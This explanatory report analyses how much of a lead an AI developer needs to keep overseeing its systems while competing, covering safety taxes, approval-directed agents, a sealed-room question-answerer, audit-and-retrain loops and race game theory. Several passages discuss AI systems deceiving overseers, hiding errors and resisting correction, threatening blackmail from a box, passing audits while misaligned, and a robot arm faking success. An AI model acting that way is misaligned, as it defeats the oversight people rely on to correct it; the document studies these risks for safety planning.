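# How Much of a Lead a Developer Needs to Deploy Overseen AI Without Racing

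## Oversight, its costs and what a lead buys

A developer of advanced AI can make a system safer by deploying it slowly and having people, or AI tools they trust, check what it does. Checking takes time and money, and a competitor that skips it saves both. How much checking a developer can do without falling behind depends a good deal on the size of its lead.

Suppose a developer's best system is six months ahead of anyone else's. Its engineers think the system is safe enough to use under close supervision, but are much less sure about using it without that supervision. They want to start it on small jobs, review its work, fix problems and widen its permissions over about a year. A second company, with about as many chips and good researchers, will not wait. If the first company takes the full year, the second will probably overtake it with a less closely supervised system, but hurrying would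 mean giving up the checks that the lead was supposed to allow time for.

Real developers describe themselves as stuck in roughly this position. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but that none could slow down alone without falling behind. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back.) Six months is also a realistic figure. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, built one plan around a leading company that spends a lead of two to nine months on safety work.

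### Oversight and the safety tax

Oversight-based AI is an AI system whose safety depends on people, or AI tools they trust, checking and approving what it does. For example, a firm might use such a system to pay its bills. The system reads each invoice, matches it to an order and drafts a payment. An older model that the firm has used for years checks every draft, and a clerk must approve any payment above $500. The firm needs to know that these two overseers will catch a bad payment and that the system can't get around them, but it doesn't need to know that the system is honest.

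The systems that AI companies oversee internally are increasingly agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, including building the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how well people oversee these agents and can intervene in what they do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and proposes tying speed to oversight. As Kaplan (2026) summarizes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common capability limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

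All this imposes a safety tax, which is the extra time or compute a safe system needs, or the capability it loses, compared with the fastest unsafe one. Many writers call it the alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial treats the two names as equivalent and warns that "tax" can mislead, since the burden is only partly financial.

The tax takes three forms, all present in the bill-paying system. The first is a one-off delay, because the firm spends two months building and testing the approval screen before the system pays its first bill. The second is slower progress on each later version, because the engineers who maintain the checks are not improving the system. The third is a less useful product, because invoices wait overnight for the clerk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided real examples of the first two in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model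 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

Weaker performance is harder to put in the same units. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, suggests converting it into compute. If the safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the unsafe model, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. In a market where customers can switch suppliers easily, Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive. Close oversight that would make a commercial product uncompetitive may still be affordable for a system used only inside the lab. Suppose that the safety research an AI does for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company could plausibly pay if the tax does not rise with each generation.

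The form of the tax that hurts most depends on what the developers are competing over. In one scenario from *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), AI improves so abruptly that whoever starts first gains control of everything that follows. A project that arrives 100 days late then loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, so a 100-day delay hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

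### Why leads are short

A lead is the time a follower at its present pace would need to reach the leader's present capability. Many published figures instead measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The two measures differ whenever the developers improve at different rates. If a follower gaining 12 points a year on some test trails by 12 points, it needs twelve months to catch up, but a leader gaining 24 points a year gained those 12 points in six. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts the best Chinese model of July 2026 about five months behind by the backward-looking measure and about nine to eleven months behind by the forward-looking one.

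Developers with comparable resources rarely gain long leads. Chips are the clearest example, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so a large advantage in chips becomes a modest advantage in time. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US companies have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese competitors, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each adds a little over three months, and a company with a quarter more chips than its competitor gains about one month. Even a large national advantage shrinks when many companies share it. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, which also published *How to pace the US frontier*, has asked why the US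 having five times the compute might leave China only three to six months behind. Part of its answer is that both countries split their chips among many companies and uses.

The lead shrinks further as researchers change employers, publish papers, write blog posts and talk at parties. A follower can also buy older training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leader paid, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. IFP thinks distillation alone recovers about half of those 13 months, which would leave a gap close to the seven-month average measured by Epoch AI, a research group.

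If the leader stops, the follower has nothing new to copy, so its catch-up time, meaning how long it would take to reach the leader's level, can be longer than the lead. ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream and keeps up with far less effort. AI Futures Project put the raw US lead over China at four to eight months and the catch-up time after a US halt at about a year.

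A leader may use its time to race or to pace. Racing means developing at full speed and accepting more risk to arrive first or avoid falling behind. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stresses that pacing does not mean halting, and that it must give companies time to safeguard their models and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so.

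### How long a lead lasts

Suppose two developers would each make one month's worth of progress per month at full speed, and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader now slows by a fraction *c*, so that it makes only 1 − *c* months' worth of progress each month. The rival keeps its pace and gains *c* months' worth on the leader every month. After *t* months the gap is *L* − *ct*, and the rival draws level when

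*t* = *L*/*c*.

With *L* = 6, the leader can slow down by 25% for 24 months, or stop completely for 6, before the rival catches up. If stopping also halves the rival's pace, because the rival had been learning from the leader, the lead shrinks by only half a month per month, and the leader can stop for 12 months. The last column below extends this assumption to smaller slowdowns, with the rival losing half as much speed as the leader.

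| Leader slows by | Months until a rival at full pace draws level | Months if half the slowdown carries over to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 120 |
| 25% | 24 | 48 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 100% (full stop) | 6 | 12 |

The long entries in the middle column make the delay look longer than it is. In 24 months at three-quarters speed, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress, so it puts off whatever it was worried about by six months, the same delay as a full stop would give. Whatever the slowdown, a leader whose rival keeps its pace can delay its own progress by exactly *L* before the rival draws level. The choice of *c* determines only when the extra time falls, but that still matters. AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late, when the risks of haste are greater and more capable AI can itself help with safety research, which is a reason not to use up the whole lead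 early.

The total also limits how much time a developer can gain by slowing down on its own. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A developer six months ahead can gain a year alone only if its rival depends on it as heavily as the last column assumes, and even then it cannot gain two years.

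The other forms of the safety tax also reduce the six-month lead. A delay of a month and a half before the slowdown begins leaves four and a half months. If close oversight also makes the system perform like one from two months earlier, the usable lead falls to two and a half months, and the developer can sustain the 25% slowdown for 10 months instead of 24.

That subtraction should use the delay to capability, which can be much smaller than the delay on the calendar. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by six weeks while other research went on, and Amodei called the postponement "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran it through AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland suspects that the model somewhat understates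 the effect. Anthropic also undertook, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. If Anthropic followed that rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of such research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A short wait repeated with each model can therefore use up more of a lead, and gain more time, than a longer one-time wait.

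### What the sum leaves out

To use the formula, a developer has to know *L*, and it usually does not. If the lead is between four and eight months, a 25% slowdown can last between 16 and 32 months. A company that plans for an eight-month lead but has only four will be caught halfway through its planned slowdown. Leads are hard to estimate partly because companies use their best models internally before announcing them. Anthropic's employees had a version of its Mythos Preview model six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Companies also keep their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a nonprofit evaluator's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated reason was that the material could accelerate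 other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company protecting its lead, but it makes the size of the lead harder for outsiders to judge.

The formula doesn't account for theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, eliminates the developer's lead overnight. AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. A company that races to build a very capable model may therefore be building it for its rival too. One that slows down while it improves security could end up with a longer lead, even though the formula counts every month of slowing as a month lost.

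A developer's lead is only as long as the gap to its closest rival. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Amodei estimates US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With a lead of two months, the 25% slowdown lasts eight months. A company that stopped alone also couldn't count on the bonus from catch-up time, because its followers would learn from whichever company took its place. If a rule bound every US developer, the lead that mattered would be the one over China, and the whole group that China learns from would have slowed.

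### What each kind of evidence can show

Argument can settle whether a safety scheme needs a world without equal rivals, since that often follows from how the scheme is meant to work, but it cannot establish how many months of lead a developer needs. Mathematical models of a race show the direction of competitive pressure given assumptions about the payoffs and what each side knows, and their results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Experiments with people in a simulated race can test whether players respond to the pressure as the models predict, though the stakes are far lower than those facing a company's board.

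Measurements come closest to supplying *L* and *c*. Researchers can measure a past lead between released models by dating the first model from each developer to reach a given score. The size of a slowdown is harder to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, so "25% slower" has no fixed meaning in points. It does have one in time, where it means that the leader now needs four months for what would have taken it three, but someone must then estimate how fast the leader would have progressed without the slowdown.

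Nobody can yet measure how much time safety work on future systems will need, so the evidence is expert estimates, and their spread is often as informative as their middle. Companies' promises are the most direct evidence of what a developer intends to do when a rival does not wait. They become much better evidence once a rival has not waited and the company has had to choose how to respond.

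## Arguments about which safety schemes need a world without equal rivals

Most arguments that an AI system will be safe concern that system alone. Their premises are about how its developer trains it and who checks its work, and their conclusion is that it won't deceive the people in charge or take control from them. Even if such an argument is sound, everyone could still be in danger, because another developer may be running a rival system, an AI of comparable power that is not under the same oversight.

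A rival AI system can do damage in four ways. It can outpace the overseen system, so that important decisions pass to whoever runs the rival. It can mislead the overseer into approving the wrong things. It can cause a catastrophe itself, which careful oversight of another system would not prevent. And its existence can push a developer to relax the oversight its safety argument relies on. These problems need different remedies. Faster checking would help a developer who is being outpaced, but it would do little about a competitor who is about to release a dangerous system.

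Four well-known safety schemes differ widely in how much they depend on there being no equal rival, and the original proposals for two of them don't mention this condition.

### An agent that does what its overseer would approve

In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend), proposed approval-directed agents. Whenever such an agent has to act, it estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action most likely to bring about some outcome, such as a larger bank balance, whether or not the overseer would approve of the means.

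The safety claim is that mistakes stay small. If Hugh, the overseer, rates actions carelessly, then Arthur, the agent, behaves carelessly, and Hugh can notice and fix the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Hugh only has to be somewhat more capable than Arthur, and he doesn't have to judge the whole future of the world. As Arthur improves, Hugh can enlist AI assistants, so that overseer and agent grow stronger together. The argument therefore depends on Arthur predicting ratings well, and on Hugh and his assistants recognizing a bad action from its description.

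A drawback of Christiano's 2014 proposal is that an action must look good to both Arthur, the agent, and Hugh, the overseer, so the weaker of the two determines the quality of the decisions. Christiano regarded unused ability in Arthur as a serious problem, but one that trial and error could fix. That is reasonable when nobody else is competing, since unused ability then only causes delay. Against a rival system that acts on its full ability, Arthur will lose any contest that depends on plans Hugh can't evaluate. The proposal describes one overseer and one agent and never discusses a competitor, so the assumption that there is no rival is only implied.

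A rival could also get at Hugh. Suppose Arthur learns from examples and so predicts whatever rating someone eventually enters. Hugh would rate a harmless action 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1, while an intruder who had taken over Hugh's terminal would rate them 0 and 1. If Arthur thinks such a takeover has probability *p* whatever Arthur itself does, the expected ratings are

harmless: 0.9(1 − *p*)  harmful: 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p*

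and the harmful action scores higher once *p* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. (The numbers are invented, but some such threshold exists whenever the intruder's ratings are the reverse of Hugh's.) Arthur gains nothing by bringing the takeover about, which was Christiano's answer to readers who worried that the agent would manipulate its own overseer. Christiano accepted that this left outside actors as the main vulnerability. With no hostile system of comparable power around, *p* can stay near zero.

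### A question-answerer in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to prove a safety result about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual task. Their design puts a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

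The system chooses its outputs only to maximize reward within the current episode. It receives all of that reward before the operator could do anything outside on its behalf, so power over the outside world would not increase its reward.

That holds only if the system has a correct picture of its own situation. It might instead come to model its reward as whatever number the computer's memory finally holds, which somebody outside could alter later. Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the system start out skeptical of models that need a lot of memory. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode, its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so a small β counts heavily against models that do so. They call a model benign if the rewards in it don't depend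 on outside events that the system's actions in that episode have caused, and they prove that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode *i*₀ onward, every model the system acts on is benign) = 1.

The proof assumes that the truth is among the models the system considers, that accurate but dangerous models need more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. A separate theorem shows that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

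No rival appears in the main text, but several steps in the argument are much weaker if there is one. Cohen and colleagues point out that assuming no tampering is normal in computer science. That assumption is bolder when another developer has an equally capable system and a motive to interfere. The room also protects the world from the system better than it protects the system from the world, because the operator leaves between episodes and a rival may influence his beliefs before he returns.

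Time is a bigger difficulty. The system earns reward for convincing answers, and for correct ones only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous. Operators who discover a bad answer can try again better informed, ask for the best argument against the next proposal, and keep going until the method works. This is sensible for a developer with unlimited episodes, but one with a rival four months behind has only the episodes that fit into four months. The theorem doesn't establish whether those are enough, since it shows that *i*₀ exists without limiting its size. The algorithm is also far too demanding to run as written, and its designers offer it as a model for practical systems that might come later.

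Cohen and colleagues' treatment of blackmail has a similar weakness. The system could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that it can act only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. But doing nothing isn't safe for an operator who went in to get help against a rival system.

In the discussion of the forum post about the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one participant argued that anyone who analyzes safety in the limit should analyze competitiveness in the limit too. If an algorithm becomes safe only by becoming hopelessly uncompetitive, its eventual safety is little guide to the safety of systems people would use. The respondent accepted this standard but denied that the design failed it. Competitiveness there meant usefulness per unit of computation, and the sealed room may do quite well by that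 measure. It does badly on speed, because a person has to read, judge and carry out everything, while other people's AI agents act directly.

### An AI that ends the danger from rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that nobody can live safely alongside unaligned rival AIs, and that the first developer with a safe enough AI would have to stop them from being built. The developer's AI would carry out one large but bounded task under close human direction, and the developer would not need to trust it with anything else. Yudkowsky calls a task big enough to end the danger a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he offers to illustrate the scale required, not as a proposed plan.

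The reasoning is that aligning an AI for a single task should be easier than aligning one to act freely, and that one well-chosen task would be enough. This reasoning also assumes that no one else reaches the same capability before the task is done. Yudkowsky states that premise openly, since it is the reason for having the task. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he doubts that even a handful of cooperating projects could prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later.

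A lead has an unusual role here. If making the system trustworthy for its task takes *s* months and the task takes *e* months, the plan needs

*s* + *e* < *L*,

where *L* is the lead. With a six-month lead, four months of preparation and one of execution leave a month to spare, while seven months of preparation leave nothing. A developer using approval-directed agents loses ground gradually as its lead shrinks, but half a pivotal act protects nobody. On the other hand, success would end the need for a lead, which none of the other schemes can offer.

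Another doubt is whether any available task would be enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, examined the claim that AI could soon give one state a decisive advantage over every other. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to install the governments it wanted. Mateusz argues that an AI could be powerful enough to wreck civilization but unable to rearrange the world reliably in its owner's favor without unacceptable moral harm. If so, a developer with an ample lead could give every rival government a reason to strike first and still fail.

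MIRI's later overview, *The Problem*, instead holds that governments can avert catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. That approach still requires that nobody build an equally powerful unaligned system, but it makes states responsible for enforcing this requirement, which is closer to what they have tried to do with other weapons.

### Repeated audits

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for systems roughly as capable as human experts. The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, then audits it repeatedly with many largely independent methods. Auditors might look inside the network for signs of hidden aims or try to provoke bad behavior in staged situations. If they find a warning sign, engineers look for its cause, rewind the training to before the problem arose and try again. Once the model appears well aligned, the developer starts deploying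 it and keeps watching for problems the audits missed.

The plan assumes that some known technique would expose a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreparable harm. It also assumes that ordinary training methods can produce an aligned model, even if nobody can predict when they will. The conclusion is that the loop will probably end after a reasonably small number of attempts and produce a model that is very likely aligned.

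The plan is meant for a world with rivals, and exists partly because of competition. Anthropic thinks a real science of alignment could take many years, and that a competitive industry with little regulation can't count on being able to wait for it. But Anthropic acknowledges that if alignment turns out to be enormously slow and expensive, the plan can succeed only if competitors and regulators give developers as much time as the job takes. This could happen, for instance, if each failed audit means throwing away much of a costly training run.

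Anthropic's advice on ambiguous warning signs is more troubling. Anthropic considers it prudent for a developer to investigate more risks, and in more depth, when the developer has reasonable assurance that others are not already taking much greater risks. By the same reasoning, a developer with a reckless rival has a reason to investigate less.

Suppose that half the models a developer trains are misaligned, that aligned models always pass the audits, and that a misaligned one has a 5% chance of passing. A model that passes then has a probability of 0.025/0.525, or about 5%, of being misaligned. If the developer drops some audits to save time and the 5% chance of passing rises to 20%, that probability becomes 17%. If nine in ten models are misaligned, a model that passes the full set of audits still has a 31% chance of being misaligned, and repeated audit failures are evidence that misaligned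 models are that common.

Repeated failures also make the audits less reliable, because a developer who retrains until the audits find nothing may be selecting for models that hide problems well. Anthropic finds it plausible that excellent versions of all its proposed audits could remain effective through thousands of rounds of retraining, but with only two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of rounds could make them ineffective.

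Anthropic also expects the plan's assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, and hopes that human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. If a rival builds the more capable systems first, that research may come too late.

The four schemes therefore need a lead for different purposes, and so for different lengths of time:

| Scheme | Does the proposal state the no-rival premise? | What the lead has to cover |
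|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents | No, it is implied | Any period when the overseer's limits hold the agent back |
| Boxed question-answerer | No, it is implied | An unknown number of episodes before the system is benign, then its working life |
| Limited task AI | Yes | Making the system safe for one task, and finishing the task |
| Repeated audits | Yes, for the case where alignment is slow | Each round of audits and retraining, then the automation of safety research |

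### Competitive methods

A developer that needs a lead to be safe depends on something it can't control. In his later research, Christiano tries to remove that dependence by looking for competitive safety methods, which add so little overhead that a developer using them keeps up with one that does not. This standard is demanding because the safe system has to be about as useful as the best unsafe one anybody could build at the same time with the same compute. The safety method also has to work with each more powerful way of training AI that researchers find.

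Approval can be one part of such a method. A person rates the actions of a weak agent, and several copies of that agent then help the person rate a slightly stronger one. The developer repeats this many times, and by the last rounds AI copies do nearly all the checking. Most of the cost of oversight comes during training, since an agent that has learned to predict the ratings doesn't have to wait for them. If the overseers check one action in a thousand, and each check costs 50 times as much as the action, oversight adds 5% to the cost.

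A method with so little overhead would deal with two of the four dangers. A rival could no longer outpace the overseen system by much, and the developer would gain little by relaxing its oversight. But the rival might still mislead the overseer or cause a catastrophe, and some developers may not use a safety method even when its overhead is very small. The argument that aligned systems could compete in such a world rests on an assumption that Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, took as a default before looking for ways it could fail.

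The name comes from games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. The second player can't have a winning strategy in Hex. If they did, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow it too, and both players would win, which is impossible.

Christiano's assumption is similar to this proof but less strict. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much influence, and they can decide later how to use it. Suppose unaligned systems control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned systems control the other 99%. If the assumption is true, the people should end up with about 99% of the influence. They don't have to copy an opponent's moves,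 since the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists.

The assumption is most plausible for ordinary economic competition. If an unaligned AI could get rich by trading shares, so could an aligned one of equal ability, and the profits would go to its owners. This depends on safety methods being competitive, because an aligned system that gets only half as much done with the same resources can't follow the same strategies as successfully. Every increase in the safety tax therefore weakens the assumption.

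It looks much weaker when some goals are easier than others to pursue by force. Suppose a system indifferent to human survival could release a pathogen that killed nearly everyone. The people it threatened could not protect themselves by releasing one too. The closest they could come would be to destroy the hostile system first, and they would need to know that it existed and where it was running.

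Force can favor the reckless even when both sides have the same weapons. Critics of the assumption illustrate this with a small game of threats, given here with slightly different numbers. A cautious side and a reckless side have equal resources. Whichever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that ruins both. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. The reckless side values its own victory at 10 and every other outcome at 0. The cautious side values its own victory at 10, the reckless side's victory at 7 and a disaster at 0.

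The reckless side prefers attacking (worth 6 to it) to waiting (worth 5). The cautious side can expect 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 if it waits for that attack, 6 if it attacks first, and 7 if it surrenders, so it surrenders. It lost because it cared more about avoiding disaster, even though it had every move its opponent had. Strategy-stealing works best when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, which is not the case when a disaster would ruin everyone.

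Another objection is that oversight may always require a lot of work. The 5% figure above assumed that a check takes 50 times the resources of one small action and that checks are rare. An agent that spends a month redesigning a chip produces one large result, and judging it properly might take nearly as long as doing the work. Some of what makes an agent good may also be impossible to explain. It might learn from millions of cases that a certain step works without being able to give a reason. An overseer who rejects such steps makes the agent weaker, and one who approves them is relying on its track record. That is reasonable when mistakes are frequent and small enough to learn from, but not when it could be impossible to recover from the first serious mistake.

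Christiano answers that in the later rounds AI assistants can help the human overseer score plans that people couldn't have followed by themselves. That may well keep the method competitive, but the safety argument then depends on the assistants being aligned and honest about what they find. No one has shown that this keeps working as systems become much more capable than people.

Competitive methods are still the best answer to ordinary commercial rivalry. If they work, a developer needs little or no lead. But they are a much less complete answer to a rival willing to use force.

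### A premise that nobody can check

A developer that does need a lead has to believe that every other AI project in the world, including any hidden ones, is behind it. It can observe that a particular competitor is behind, but it can't confirm by observation that no secret project exists. If it searches and finds nothing, how much that should reassure it depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an equally powerful hidden project exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time. After an empty search, the chance that one exists is 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. If the search would succeed only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%.

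A company can make ordinary business plans with a 4% uncertainty about whether it has a hidden rival. But in a safety argument that is supposed to show the chance of catastrophe is far below 1%, that possibility could easily account for most of the remaining risk.

Uncertainty about rivals also makes it easy to justify deploying early. Doing so makes sense if a competitor is about to release something more dangerous, and a developer that doesn't know what its competitors are doing can nearly always imagine that one of them is about to. Two careful developers could each conclude that their own system was safer and should be deployed first.

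One reply is that a safety argument can have an expiry date, and the developer can renew it when new evidence comes in. Suppose a good estimate, made two months ago, put the nearest rival six months behind the system the developer is now using. If the rival's pace hasn't changed, it will reach that system's level in about four months. Allowing two months for error, the developer could keep assuming for two more months that no rival has an equal system, and then check again.

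This is an improvement, but it suits some schemes better than others. Renewal fits naturally at the end of each episode for the boxed question-answerer and before each new deployment for the repeated audits, but a pivotal act has no such point once it is under way. Renewal also doesn't reveal secret projects, because the date depends on the nearest rival that the developer knows about.

It also leaves open what happens when the evidence runs out. If a rival has caught up, switching off the overseen system gives the rival the advantage, while keeping it running at a competitive speed may mean loosening the oversight. Unless the developer has decided in advance what to do, and has some reason to stick to that decision, it will probably find grounds to renew the deployment.

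### Whether seeking a lead is itself racing

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objects to trying to gain a lead. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacks a strategy that Amodei had called the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to hardware. The coalition would then use its advantage, even a temporary one, to bargain from a position of strength.

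Tegmark considers "scaling quickly" a euphemism for racing. He argues that China would see the attempt and do the same, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides would lose if either finished, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser.

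Those who favor a lead usually answer that China will race whatever the United States does, so holding back would only give the lead away. Mateusz found little support for this as of early 2025. Chinese leaders clearly wanted to be first in AI technology, but the available evidence suggested they were interested in particular applications, not world domination. A crash program in the United States might therefore start the race it was meant to win. That evidence is now nearly two years old. Chinese companies have since stayed within months of the frontier, so they are competing hard, but this doesn't show what their government would do if its rivals slowed down.

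A better answer is that a developer can use its lead to pace development, as Amodei has since called for. Whether this works depends on where the lead came from. Suppose a leader sprints, reaches a dangerous level of capability four months earlier than it otherwise would have, and gains two months on its rival by doing so. If it then delays crossing that level by two months to do safety work, it still crosses two months earlier than if it had never sprinted. A lead that comes from better security or from restricting a rival's chips does not bring that date forward. The entente strategy included both kinds of lead, and Tegmark's objection is much stronger against the sprinting than against the rest. However, a rival that loses access to chips may still treat that as an attack.

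Much of the remaining disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. Suppose that without a push for a lead there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI and, if they keep control, a 30% chance that an authoritarian power uses it to dominate everyone else. The total chance of disaster is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%. If the push cuts the risk of domination from 30% to 10%, it is worthwhile as long as it doesn't raise the chance of losing control above about 38%. The more likely someone thinks people are to keep control, the more reason they have to care who wins. Tegmark thinks control will very probably fail whoever develops the AI first, which leaves little reason to care.

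Tegmark proposes replacing the race with "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. To protect itself, each country would require developers to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies must. Systems that nobody knew how to control would have to wait. The United States and China could later press other countries to adopt similar rules.

This approach has the advantage that no country would need a lead, but it works only if every powerful government agrees about the danger. A government that believes it already knows how to control AGI has no selfish reason to stop. People can also use a controllable tool to help build an uncontrollable system, so the rules would have to cover what such tools may do as well as how they behave. Tegmark accepts that reasonable standards would probably ban unrestricted super-assistants.

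### The dangerous valley

Partly successful safety work can make matters worse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the dangerous valley. If a system is obviously unsafe, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very safe, releasing it does little harm. A system between these extremes can pose a risk that is low enough for the developer to accept but still too high for everyone else.

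The range of risks that a developer would accept but the public should not can be wide. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing a system and would lose $100 billion, everything it has, in a catastrophe. It releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. The public would gain $50 billion and could lose $10 trillion, so it should want the system released only if the chance is below 0.5%. If the risk is 40%, the developer doesn't release the system. If safety researchers reduce the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and the public takes on an expected loss of $500 billion for a gain of $50 billion.

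A rival widens the range of risks at which a developer will release its AI. If waiting would cost the developer another $20 billion in lost customers, it will accept any risk of catastrophe up to 30%. It may accept an even higher risk if it believes a competitor will soon cause the same catastrophe anyway, since its own release then seems to add less danger.

This matters for the repeated audits, which are meant to reduce risk step by step and so may pass through the valley. A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can make a system look safer than it is. In one case, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. They note that the same problem arises before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that might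 be dangerous even in the laboratory.

Guest and colleagues suggest several remedies. A licensing regime would let a regulator block a developer's release. Under a "windfall clause", developers would give away profits above a very high level, so they would have less to gain from taking a risk. Better security and limits on access to large computing clusters would reduce the number of developers who could make the mistake, though Guest and colleagues recognize that such limits may concentrate power.

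A license that binds only one country's developers leaves a foreign rival free to release what it likes, so those developers still lose as much by waiting as they did before. An agreement that also covered the rival could remove that loss. In the example above, it would lower the risk the developer accepts from 30% back to 10%, which is still 20 times what the public should tolerate.

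## Mathematical models of a race between developers

The risk one developer takes affects how much risk its rivals will take. If one developer drops a month of testing, its rivals may do the same, and the first may then drop another month. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, to find the point where this stops. That point is a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

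### How a lead turns into safety

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum µ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

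A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds another one winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

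*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

A leader that set its level of precaution above *D*/*e* would tempt the runner-up to cut corners and pass it. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1, as Armstrong and colleagues report. Complete safety is a level of 1, so it needs a lead *D* of at least *e*.

With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, because it would have to cut its safety to 0.05, which makes winning worth 0.05 to it, and letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Either halving *e* or doubling the lead would double the leader's safety to 0.5.

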